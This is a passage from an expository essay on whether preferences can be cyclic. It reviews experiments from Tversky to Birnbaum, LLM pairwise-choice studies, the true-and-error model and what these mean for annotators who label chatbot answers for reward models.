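The most direct attempt to find separate rankings within a single source of choices also used language models. Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. They saw each pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, and had to choose one of the two items.

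Before fitting any rankings, they tested whether a single score per item could explain the choices. For every three items x, y and z, ordered from highest to lowest average win rate, they measured how far P(x,z) fell short of the level that strong stochastic transitivity requires, then averaged the shortfalls. They then simulated choices in which the probability of picking an item depended only on the difference between the two items' average win rates. The average shortfall was significantly larger in the real choices than in the simulated ones for nearly every model and task, even when the instructions and the order of the items stayed fixed.

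In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Most of the violations need not be cycles like this, since pairs that differ in difficulty can cause violations too.

The test rules out models in which each item has one score and independent noise of the same kind affects every item. Bradley–Terry is one of these models, so the result matters for anyone who trains a reward model on such choices. Chawla and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices, because they rely on the claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. By Block and Marschak's theorem, the choices of Jim's adviser fit a random utility model, yet they violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

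To look for several rankings, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the language model in effect picks one of the five sets of scores at random and then follows it, apart from some probability of flipping a coin. They summarised each fit by the effective number of rankings,

k = exp(−Σ π_i ln π_i),

where π_i is the share of choices that follow ranking i. Two rankings with equal shares give a value of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits where the estimation procedure did not converge well.

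| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In nine of the 28 cases, one ranking accounted for all or nearly all of the choices. The highest values for the number of rankings are close to five, the maximum the method allows. In simulations, the method recovered the true rankings less accurately when there were five.

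A mixture has more parameters than a single Bradley–Terry model, so it always fits the same data at least as well. Chawla and colleagues therefore held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those choices from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Several models had between two and five effective rankings even for jokes and city populations, so some of the additional rankings seem to improve predictions of new choices very little.

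Switching between rankings also doesn't explain everything that the first test found. On the half-life task, Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking, but its typical shortfall was 0.041 larger than a single score would produce. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about four rankings, and its shortfall was only 0.021 larger. Something other than a change of ranking must cause Gemma's violations, perhaps pairs that differ in difficulty.

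Even where the mixture model predicts choices well, its rankings need not represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Similarly, an annotator might sometimes misread an answer about bread and then judge it wrongly in every comparison. Under the error view, this is a mistake, but the mixture model represents it as another ranking.

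They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas. About 59% of choices followed a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% followed one that protects doctors and executives. Because these choices came from many people, the rankings may belong to different individuals, so the result is not evidence that any one person switches between them.

Saying that a language model switches between rankings raises a further difficulty. Jim's adviser keeps the same ranking all Monday, so anyone could discover it by offering her all three pairs that day. Chawla and colleagues put each question to the model separately, so no ranking had to determine more than one answer. They claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and they acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern.

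### Mixtures that include cyclic preferences

Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture including cyclic preferences might also explain their data. They prefer their own model because it excludes most possible patterns of choice and still fits nearly every participant. They argue that the simplest adequate model should stand until someone finds a better one.

An adviser whose preferences are never transitive could produce the same totals as Jim's adviser. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on two thirds of days, and has the reverse preferences on the other third. She would then choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. If Jim had offered all three pairs on the same day, his own adviser would have given him a ranking, while this one would have given him a cycle.

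## The view that some preferences are cyclic

An annotator who applies one fixed rule to every pair, without errors or changes of mind, can still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This can happen when she compares two options attribute by attribute instead of giving each option its own value. Researchers who know the rule can predict which options would produce a cycle and in which direction.

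### Ignoring small differences

Tversky designed his gambles around a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it looks first at the attribute she considers most important. If the options differ enough on that attribute, she picks the better one. If not, she treats them as equal and moves to the next attribute. Across the five gambles, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 for a to 11/24 for e, while the payoff falls from $5.00 to $4.00. Someone who looks at the odds first but ignores gaps of up to 2/24 would choose as follows:

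| Gap in odds | She chooses by | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | Payoff | a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e |
| 2/24 | Payoff | a over c, b over d, c over e |
| 3/24 | Odds | d over a, e over b |
| 4/24 | Odds | e over a |

She chooses each gamble twice, so her coefficient of consistence is 0, although she follows her rule perfectly. The majority choices of Tversky's participant 1 match all ten choices in the table. Participant 6's majority choices match those of someone who ignores gaps of up to 3/24.

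The rule can be a sensible way to use imprecise information. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, discuss an employer who values intelligence above experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If she ignores differences of up to three points, she prefers a candidate with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience to one with 117 and three years. She also prefers the candidate with 117 to one with 120 and no experience, but she prefers the candidate with 120 to the one with 115.

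Tversky's second experiment was a harder test of the rule because he estimated each person's threshold before predicting their choices. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose between hypothetical college applicants, described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He told them that ability was the most important. Applicants with higher ability had lower ranks on the other two traits. Fifteen students mostly ignored small differences in ability but chose the abler applicant when the difference was large. Tversky estimated the gap at which each of these students began to choose by ability, and used it to select five new applicants for that student. About two weeks later, the students judged every pair in their set three times.

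The participants chose the less able applicant in 78% of comparisons between neighbours in the set, and the more able one in 87% of comparisons between applicants three or four steps apart. On average, 31% of their triads were circular, more than coin flips would produce. Tversky calculated that the lexicographic semiorder would make 30% of triads circular, and that choice probabilities satisfying weak stochastic transitivity would make only 20% circular.

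Switching between rankings is harder to exclude. As with Tversky's gambles, students who switched could follow the predicted cycle through all five options in up to 80% of their choices. The students followed it in 183 of 225 choices, or 81%. A mixture of rankings could therefore explain the result, but only if nearly every ranking differed from the cycle in just one choice.

Later evidence for the rule is mostly negative. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), newer studies, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez's, did not reproduce the behaviour Tversky reported, and few people's choices fit a lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum (2010) tested another consequence of such rules. If two changes are each too small to affect a choice alone, someone who considers one attribute at a time should also ignore them together. In four studies, most people combined the attributes instead, and very few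 showed the predicted cycle.

Ranyard and Taylor are more favourable to cyclic preferences in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. They reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambles and fitted a more flexible model, in which people weigh the difference on each attribute and add up the results. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. But it can also produce transitive choices, so a good fit alone does not show that someone's preferences are cyclic.

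### Counting the attributes each option wins

Under majority rule, a person chooses whichever option is better on more attributes, however large or small the differences are. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who use several criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

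| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Sixty-two students compared three candidates, A, B and C, in pairs. The candidates ranked ABC in intelligence, BCA in looks and CAB in wealth, the same pattern as the three voters' rankings in Condorcet's paradox. A was therefore better than B on two of the three attributes, as B was than C and C was than A. Seventeen students chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and none chose the reverse cycle. The other 45 had transitive preferences, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence.

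Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that the experiment was informal, that the choices were hypothetical, and that most students evidently did not find majority rule compelling. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think the rule would be more tempting if the attributes seemed equally important and were hard to trade off. If one option were better on 11 of 12 attributes, many people would simply choose it. But with 12 options, choosing this way can still produce a cycle.

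Wang, He and He returned to the choice of partners in *Transitive mate preferences*, using a more thorough method. They had participants judge the same pairs repeatedly, and compared four transitive models with four that allow cycles. They concluded that preferences for partners are transitive.

Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, built an experiment on the same rule at the University of Kiel. They asked 98 economics students to choose between health prospects that differed in the risk of immediate death, years of life if they survived, and days of migraine per week:

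| Prospect | Risk of death | Years of life | Migraine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

B beats A on years and migraine, C beats B on risk and years, and A beats C on risk and migraine. A second set of three prospects had the same structure. The students made some of the choices at the start of a class and the rest at the end, so that they could not check their answers for consistency.

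Errors can produce more cycles in one direction than in the other, so Schmidt and Stolpe first tried the prospects on 40 other students and adjusted them so that similar numbers of people would hold rankings one error away from each cycle. In the main experiment, these numbers were 52 and 40 for the first set of prospects and 47 and 43 for the second.

Only one student produced the predicted cycle in the first set, while five produced its reverse. In the second set, the numbers were two and six. Neither difference was statistically significant, and an error rate below 10% would be enough to produce this many cycles. Majority rule may have failed here because it requires people to treat a 33-point difference in the risk of death as no more important than one day of migraine. May's students had only verbal descriptions, which give less sense of how large the differences are.

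### Weighing the differences and adding them up

Majority rule and the lexicographic semiorder are extreme cases of what Tversky called the additive difference model. A person compares x and y on each attribute, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. She prefers x to y if

Σ φ_i(u_i(x_i) − u_i(y_i)) > 0,

where u_i(x_i) is the value she places on x's level of attribute i, and φ_i converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. Reversing the comparison only changes the sign, so φ_i(−δ) = −φ_i(δ).

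Suppose an annotator rates three answers about bread as follows:

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If advantages are proportional to differences, only the totals matter. Each answer totals 6, so she is indifferent between them. Now suppose a two-point difference counts for less than twice as much as a one-point difference. If she takes the square root of each difference, for example, A's advantage over B is 1 − √2 + 1 ≈ 0.59. B has the same advantage over C, and C has it over A, so her preferences are cyclic. If large differences count disproportionately more and she squares each difference, A's advantage over B is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. She then prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, which is the reverse cycle.

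Tversky proved that when options vary on three or more attributes, the model guarantees transitivity only if every φ_i is a straight line through zero. With two attributes, the functions may be curved but must have the same shape apart from scale. With one attribute, preferences are always transitive. So a person who considers every attribute can still have cyclic preferences among some possible options if she gives large differences too much or too little weight.

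Regret theory applies the same idea to gambles by treating each possible outcome of chance as an attribute. If state s has probability p_s, the person prefers x to y when

Σ p_s φ(u(x_s) − u(y_s)) > 0,

where φ gives extra weight to large differences. Schmidt and Stolpe cite a set of gambles from the 1991 experiment by Loomes and colleagues:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
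| F | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| G | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| H | £5 | £5 | £5 |

As a simple version, we can use the amounts of money as values and square the differences:

- **F against G:** −0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 4.5² − 0.3 × 2² = 2.38, so she chooses F.
- **G against H:** 0.4 × 5² − 0.6 × 2² = 7.6, so she chooses G.
- **H against F:** −0.7 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 4² = 0.43, so she chooses H.

In the experiment, 28 people's choices formed this cycle and only one person's formed the reverse. However, Birnbaum and Schmidt found far fewer such cycles when they reused gambles from the same study.

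Someone who cares only about which gamble pays more, and not by how much, follows the most-probable-winner rule. Under this rule, φ in the formula is 1 for any win and −1 for any loss. She would choose G over F because G pays more with probability 0.7. She would likewise choose F over H (probability 0.7) and H over G (0.6). This is the reverse of the cycle that regret theory predicts.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

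Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used the most-probable-winner rule to look for gambles that might produce cycles. It is the basis of a paradox that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described in 1959. In one of Butler and Pogrebna's sets, each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10), Z = (27, 5, 5).

The gambles are independent. X pays more than Y whenever X pays £15, which has probability 2/3. Y pays more than Z whenever Z pays £5, which also has probability 2/3. Z pays more than X if Z pays £27 (probability 1/3), or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3 (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total probability of 5/9. Someone who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

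The experimenters gave 100 University of Warwick undergraduates ten sets like this one and a control set from earlier research. The students judged every pair twice, with other tasks in between. They could not declare a tie, and afterwards each played one chosen gamble for real money. On average, 26.5% of triads in the ten sets were circular, compared with 6% in the control set. For the set above, the rate was 59% in the first round and 60% in the second.

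The students repeated 68% of their choices, so they were not choosing at random, even though their cycle rate of 26.5% is close to what coin flips would produce. When a student made the same three choices in both rounds, those choices formed a cycle 32% of the time. The 51 most consistent students produced an average of 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the others. If errors had caused most of the cycles, the more consistent students should have produced fewer.

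The rate of about 60% is even harder to explain with transitive preferences. If each person held one ranking and erred no more than half the time on any pair, at most 50% of triads would be circular. If people drew a new ranking for every choice and made no errors, at most one third would be. Birnbaum's reanalysis, which allowed for errors, also supported cyclic preferences in some of the sets. In a later experiment, Birnbaum found significant evidence of cyclic preferences in seven of 22 people.

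Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three gambles together. In the set above, 48.5% of these rankings put Y first. Anyone who ranks Y first must prefer it to Z, yet only 35.5% of the pairwise choices favoured Y over Z. If the same mixture of rankings applied to both tasks, it could not produce both figures. But seeing a third gamble may change how people judge the other two. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people who compare Z with a sure £10 concentrate on the £27 prize, and pay more attention to the probabilities once X is present.

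Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one that inspired the design. Across the ten sets, 19% of triads followed the reverse cycle (X over Z, Z over Y, and Y over X) and 7% followed the most-probable-winner cycle. In the set with the highest rate, at least 86 of the 119 cycles were reverse cycles.

Another set changed these gambles slightly, to (15, 15, 5), (10, 10, 10) and (30, 3, 3). X now pays more than Z with probability 2/3, so the rule no longer produces a cycle, and the number of cycles fell from 119 to 42 out of 200. But the main change was between Y and Z, which the rule does not explain, because Y is more likely to pay more in both sets. Choices of Z fell from 129 to 57, perhaps because people disliked the lower minimum prize.

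### How well the rules predict direction

The best argument for cyclic preferences is that a rule can predict both which options will produce a cycle and which way it will go. The experiments that counted both directions have a mixed record:

| Options | Rule | Predicted cycle | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May's marriage partners | Majority rule | 17 of 62 people | 0 |
| Kiel health prospects, first set | Majority rule | 1 of 98 people | 5 |
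| Kiel health prospects, second set | Majority rule | 2 of 98 people | 6 |
| Gambles F, G and H | Regret theory | 28 people | 1 |
| Butler and Pogrebna's ten sets | Most probable winner | 7% of triads | 19% |

Even a successful prediction may have another explanation, because errors around rankings can also favour one direction. May's result is a good test of this reply. Errors that were equally likely on every pair could not explain it, just as they could not explain the 23 to 0 split in the regret theory experiment. Unequal errors could explain it if all 17 students with cycles really ranked the candidates by intelligence and made a mistake only between A and C. But then, counting the 21 who did rank them by intelligence, 45% of 38 people would have made this mistake and none would have made any other, which is possible but strained.

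Switching explains May's result more easily. Suppose each student decided each pair by a single attribute, choosing intelligence 56% of the time and looks and wealth 22% each. On average, 16.6 of the 62 students would produce the predicted cycle, 1.7 would produce its reverse, and 21.1 would rank the candidates by intelligence. The actual numbers were 17, 0 and 21. May's experiment therefore can't distinguish people who count attributes from people who use whichever attribute comes to mind. Repeating the choices could help separate the two, because someone who counts attributes should produce the same cycle again.

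The rules can also explain cycles in either direction after the fact. In the bread example, squaring the differences instead of taking their square roots reverses the cycle. In Tversky's gambles, a lexicographic semiorder that starts with payoff instead of odds reverses the cycle. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, report reversed cycles of this kind in two existing datasets of choices between gambles. People repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger payoff.

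A predicted direction is therefore convincing only if the researcher fixed the rule and its details beforehand, as Tversky did with the college applicants. Butler and Pogrebna did not predict a direction, because they expected opposing influences on their gambles. Their evidence depends on how often people produced cycles and repeated them. Butler (2020) defends the decision not to predict a direction in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*.

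### Accuracy, tone and length

An annotator could easily apply a lexicographic semiorder to chatbot answers. Suppose she puts accuracy first but can't reliably detect a difference of one point out of ten, and uses tone to decide between answers that seem equally accurate. Answer A scores 7 for accuracy and 9 for tone, B scores 8 and 7, and C scores 9 and 5. She prefers A to B and B to C because of tone, but C to A because a two-point difference in accuracy is large enough to notice.

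Majority rule is plausible if the annotator has to fill in a form. If she has to mark which answer is more accurate, which has the better tone and which has the better length, she may give her overall vote to the answer that wins on two of the three. Tversky expected people to compare options attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one at a time, and to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time. An annotator who reads one long answer and then the other may therefore be less prone to cycles than one who works through a checklist.

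Answers may also cover different topics. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people gave more weight to an attribute when they had information about it for both options. For example, answer A might explain yeast well and kneading badly, B might explain yeast badly and oven temperature well, and C might explain kneading well and oven temperature badly. An annotator who focuses on the topic that both answers in a pair cover will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

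No published experiment seems to have measured how an annotator weighs such qualities and then tested whether her choices between AI responses form the predicted cycles. In a related study, *Measurements of Rationality*, Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017) asked 209 people to make 26 choices between options with three equally important attributes. Some compared apartments by rent, location and neighbourhood, while others saw the same scores without being told what they stood for. People whose choices suggested that they evaluated each option separately had highly transitive preferences. This fits the theory, but the link is partly true by definition, because Sleboda and Sokolowska inferred people's strategies from their choices, and anyone who always chooses the option with the higher total must be transitive.

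### Whether a cyclic preference must be a mistake

The classic argument against cyclic preferences, known as the money pump, is that others can exploit a person who holds them. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently has B. She should be willing to pay a small amount to exchange B for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B. She then has B again but less money, and a trader could repeat the process indefinitely.

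Cyclic preferences also let whoever sets the order of comparisons decide the result. If the annotator compares A with C and then the winner with B, she ends up with B. If she starts with A and B instead, she ends up with C.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit reply that the money pump doesn't work when the value of an option depends on what the person rejected. Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who will reward a broker for choosing the portfolio that earns more than the other one in the pair. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B always pays $3 million, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9, so the cyclic choices give the broker the better chance of a reward in every pair. A trader can't exploit the broker by offering a series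 of exchanges, because the chance of a reward from holding A depends on whether the broker rejected B or C.

This reply works less well for chatbot answers, because how well an answer helps a baker does not depend on which other answer the annotator rejected. Baumann (2022) defends some cycles on more general grounds in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, arguing that choice is essentially comparative and that the value of a difference need not be proportional to its size.

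Tversky makes a more modest defence, which is that comparing complex options properly takes effort, and a simple rule may usually give good results even if someone can construct a set of options on which it produces a cycle. His participants generally thought that people's choices should be transitive. When one student in the applicant experiment saw the cycles in their own choices, they assumed they had made a mistake. After Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

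## Estimating error from repeated answers

Researchers who look for cyclic preferences disagree about what to count. Regenwetter and colleagues use choice proportions, such as how often an annotator picked A over B out of 20 times. Birnbaum argues that researchers must also look at which answers the annotator gave together, because very different preferences can produce the same proportions.

### Why choice proportions can mislead

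Errors alone can make choices violate the triangle inequality. Bob's adviser, for example, might have ranked the meeting places ABC every day but erred 10% of the time on A and B, 10% on B and C, and 30% on A and C. Those error rates would produce the total of 2.1 (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3), above the limit of 2.

Conversely, suppose an annotator makes no errors but holds three different sets of preferences, each a third of the time: the ranking ABC, the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the reverse cycle. She chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds, and C over A one third. These proportions add up to only 1.67, so her choices satisfy the triangle inequality. They also satisfy weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, yet her preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

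At least two other kinds of annotator would produce the same proportions as she does:

| Annotator | Rounds of three choices that form a cycle | Same answer when a pair comes up twice in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences two thirds of the time, no errors | 67% | 100% |
| Ranks ABC two thirds of the time and CBA otherwise, no errors | 0% | 100% |
| Always ranks ABC, errs a third of the time on every pair | 22% | 56% |

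The number of cycles and the agreement between repeated answers distinguish the three annotators, assuming the first two keep the same preferences for a whole session.

### The true-and-error model

The true-and-error model assumes that an annotator's preferences stay the same during a short session but may change before the next one. Under this assumption, if she gives two different answers to the same question within a session, one of them must be an error.

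For a single pair, let p be the probability that she prefers A during a session and e her error rate. The model assumes that her errors are independent of one another, so each pair of answers has the following probability:

| First answer | Second answer | Probability | If p = 0.7 and e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | p(1−e)² + (1−p)e² | 57% |
| A | B | e(1−e) | 9% |
| B | A | e(1−e) | 9% |
| B | B | pe² + (1−p)(1−e)² | 25% |

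The two middle rows add up to 2e(1−e), the same reversal rate as for someone whose preference never changes. This rate does not depend on p, so a researcher can estimate the error rate without knowing which answer she prefers or how often she changes her mind between sessions. The frequencies of AA and BB then give an estimate of p. The model can also be tested, because it predicts that A followed by B will be as common as B followed by A.

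This annotator chooses A 66% of the time. If each answer were an independent draw with that probability, she would reverse 45% of her answers instead of 18%. In the model, her errors are independent, but her two answers in a session are correlated because both depend on the same preference.

To test transitivity, the researcher asks about all three pairs twice per session. There are eight possible sets of preferences (six rankings and two cycles), each with its own probability, and each pair has its own error rate. The probability that she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A both times is

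p(cycle) × (1−e₁)²(1−e₂)²(1−e₃)² + p(ABC) × (1−e₁)²(1−e₂)²e₃² + …,

with one term for each of the eight sets of preferences. With error rates of 0.1, someone who ranks the answers ABC makes these cyclic choices 8.1% of the time in one round, but only 0.7% of the time in both. Someone who really has the cyclic preferences makes them 73% of the time in one round and 53% in both. A repeated cycle is therefore much stronger evidence than a single one.

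Six pairwise choices have 64 possible combinations. The researcher finds the preference-pattern probabilities and error rates that best fit the frequencies of these combinations, then refits the model with the probabilities of the two cyclic patterns set to zero. If the fit is significantly worse, errors and changes in the annotator's ranking cannot by themselves explain the choices. The researcher should also check that the full model fits, since the test relies on its assumptions.

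### Birnbaum's study of individuals

Birnbaum applied this test to individuals in an online experiment in April 2020. It used the four sets of gambles that had produced the most cycles for Butler and Pogrebna, with prizes in dollars. A single draw from an urn of red, white and blue marbles now decided the prizes of both gambles in a pair, so participants could compare the two gambles colour by colour.

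Each session had 26 choices: the 12 pairs from the four sets, each shown twice with the positions swapped, and two checks in which one gamble was never worse than the other. Twenty-four students completed 30 sessions each, so each student saw each of the 12 pairs 60 times. Birnbaum excluded two students who seemed to be choosing at random. Among the other 22, the median agreement between repeated answers was 90%.

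Most students had transitive preferences most of the time, and for 20 of the 22, their most common set of preferences was a ranking. But seven students had significant cyclic preferences at least part of the time. In this table, the "winner" cycle means always choosing the gamble more likely to pay more.

| Participant | Agreement within sessions | Estimated share of cyclic preferences | Choice proportions satisfy the triangle inequality? |
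|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 92% | 95% (winner) | No |
| 17 | 95% | 52% (winner) | No |
| 20 | 83% | 34% (winner), 11% (reverse) | Yes |
| 23 | 88% | 33% (reverse) | Yes |
| 15 | 96% | 22% (reverse) | No |
| 13 | 97% | 19% (reverse) | No |
| 18 | 92% | 8% (reverse) | Yes |

The model classified about 14% of the 22 students' preferences as cyclic, 9% in the winner direction and 5% in the reverse. Simulations and resampling of the data identified the same seven people.

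Participant 20 is a real example of misleading proportions. For 21 sessions, this student usually ranked the gambles in two of the sets and was less consistent in the other two. From session 22, the student almost always followed the winner cycle in all four sets, and in the last eight sessions made the same cyclic choices every time. Averaging over all 30 sessions hides this change, because the proportions around the cycle then add up to between 1.5 and 1.8 in every set, below the limit of 2.

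The sudden change after more than 500 choices may mean that participant 20 had started picking whichever gamble pays more on two of the three colours, a shortcut that produces exactly this cycle. That would still be a cyclic preference in the model's sense, but it might not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

Participant 17 almost perfectly followed the winner cycle in two sets of gambles and a single ranking in the other two. The 52% estimate therefore reflects a difference between the gambles, not repeated changes in the student's preferences.

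However, 14 of the 22 students did change, making choices that differed significantly more between sessions that were further apart. On average, students reversed 13.5% of their answers within a session and 18.1% between sessions. Error therefore caused more inconsistency than changes in preference did, at least over two hours.

In this model, a "true" preference is simply one that a person repeats. Five students failed the checks more than half the time, for example by taking a certain $8 over a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. Two of them failed every check but agreed with themselves 99% of the time. These two seem to have picked the safer gamble without looking further. The model treats this as a true preference, just as it would treat the choices of an annotator who misread the instructions and judged every answer by the wrong standard.

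### The reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna's data

Butler and Pogrebna's 100 participants judged every pair twice, so Birnbaum could also apply the model to their data. Here the probabilities describe the share of people who held each set of preferences. On average across the 11 sets of gambles, about 18% of people had preferences that followed the reverse cycle and about 11% the winner cycle.

The 18% figure is more reliable. Most of it comes from the three sets with convincing evidence of cycles, where the estimates were 51%, 38% and 34%. The lowest value in any of their 95% confidence intervals was 19%.

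The 11% average for the winner cycle depends heavily on two sets that the model fits badly. In one, the model estimated that 37% of people held the winner cycle, but nobody made those choices in the first round and 18 people did in the second. The model cannot represent this difference because it assumes that preferences were the same in both rounds. Without these two sets, the averages fall to about 6% for the winner cycle and about 16% for the reverse cycle.

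Butler accepts that the evidence is stronger for the reverse cycle and regards the reanalysis as a useful supplement. He adds that not everyone considers the true-and-error model uniquely suited to testing transitivity.

### The dispute over independent answers

Regenwetter and colleagues' test treats a person's 20 answers about a pair as independent draws with a fixed probability. If that assumption is correct, the choice proportions contain all the useful information in the data. If people instead keep a preference for a while and then change it, the combinations of answers contain information that the proportions leave out.

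Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, checked this assumption of independence using the 2011 experiment's version of Tversky's gambles. For each of the 18 students, Birnbaum compared every two of the 20 rounds and counted how many of the ten choices differed. If the answers were independent, shuffling the 20 answers for each pair of gambles among the rounds should not systematically change these counts.

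One test was whether the counts varied more than they did after shuffling, as they would if some rounds were nearly identical and others nearly opposite. The other was whether rounds further apart differed more. Four students failed the first test and six failed the second, when chance alone would produce about one failure in each. Eight students failed at least one. Participant 2's early answers differed markedly from the later ones, and none of 100,000 shuffles produced as much variation as the real data.

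Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a team that included Regenwetter, disputed this in *Reply*. They used another test, which counts how often a person's answer about a pair changes from one presentation to the next. It rejected independence in only about 3% of 540 cases, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. They found that the false-positive rates of Birnbaum's tests depended on the choice probabilities, and even on which option in a pair the researcher coded as 1. When they applied Birnbaum's tests to all three sets of prizes from the experiment, no student failed the same test in all three.

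Birnbaum replied that looking at one pair at a time cannot show whether answers about different pairs change together. Studying height and weight separately likewise cannot show whether they are correlated. He also noted that 29 of the 108 results in Cha and colleagues' table were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce about five.

The false-positive rates don't seem to be a serious problem. In Cha and colleagues' simulations, tests meant to have a 5% rate had rates between 4.2% and 6.4%, much too close to 5% to explain 29 significant results. We also shouldn't expect every student to fail in every set, because 20 rounds are too few to detect most departures from independence. Birnbaum's later study, which had more sessions, supports him too. Independence failed the test of variation for 18 of the 22 students, and the other four had essentially one fixed set of preferences.

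However, dependent answers are not evidence of cyclic preferences, since someone who moved slowly from one ranking to another would also produce them. Cha and colleagues correctly note that only their statistical test requires independence, not the triangle inequality. A person who always holds some ranking and makes no errors satisfies the inequality on average, however slowly the ranking changes. Birnbaum's evidence therefore weakens the argument that the 2011 students must have been transitive because their proportions fit, but it does not show that any of them had cyclic preferences. The true-and-error model could not settle this with those data, because the students saw each pair only once per round.

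### Whether preferences hold still within a session

Cha and colleagues also object that the researcher decides when preferences may change, while the participant does not know where one block of questions ends and the next begins. They argue that the model would fit any data if preferences and errors could change at any moment.

The objection matters most for someone who changes rankings from one choice to the next. Suppose an annotator draws a new ranking for every choice, with equal chances of ABC, BCA and CAB. Each answer then follows the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability two thirds, independently of the others. An annotator who always has that cyclic preference and errs a third of the time would give each answer with the same probability. The true-and-error model would therefore fit the first annotator's answers perfectly by treating her preferences as always cyclic,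 even though she has a ranking at every moment.

Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated data from 57 models to find out how much such violations matter. Some of the models broke the assumptions about stable preferences or independent errors. According to Birnbaum, the test still distinguished transitive from cyclic preferences in these simulations, but the example above shows that it cannot do so in every case.

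Agreement within sessions helps identify cases where the test may fail. An annotator who draws a new ranking for every choice and makes no errors would give six answers that all fit a cycle at most 8.8% of the time. Participant 12's estimated preferences and error rates imply about 71%. All seven students with significant cycles repeated at least 83% of their answers within sessions, whereas the annotator in the example would repeat only 56%. Each session also lasted only about four minutes and used a random order, so a change of ranking would rarely happen at the right moment to produce the same cycle twice.

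Short sessions make memory a greater problem. Suppose an annotator ranks three answers ABC, errs 10% of the time on each pair, and repeats her first choice whenever she sees a pair again. She never contradicts herself, so the model estimates her error rate as zero. It then counts the 9% of rounds in which her errors form a cycle as cyclic preferences. Swapping the positions of the answers does little to prevent this if she recognises the text.

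Longer gaps between repeated questions reduce the effect of memory but give preferences more time to change. Tasks done in the gap may also change preferences, as ranking the gambles may have done for Butler and Pogrebna's participants.

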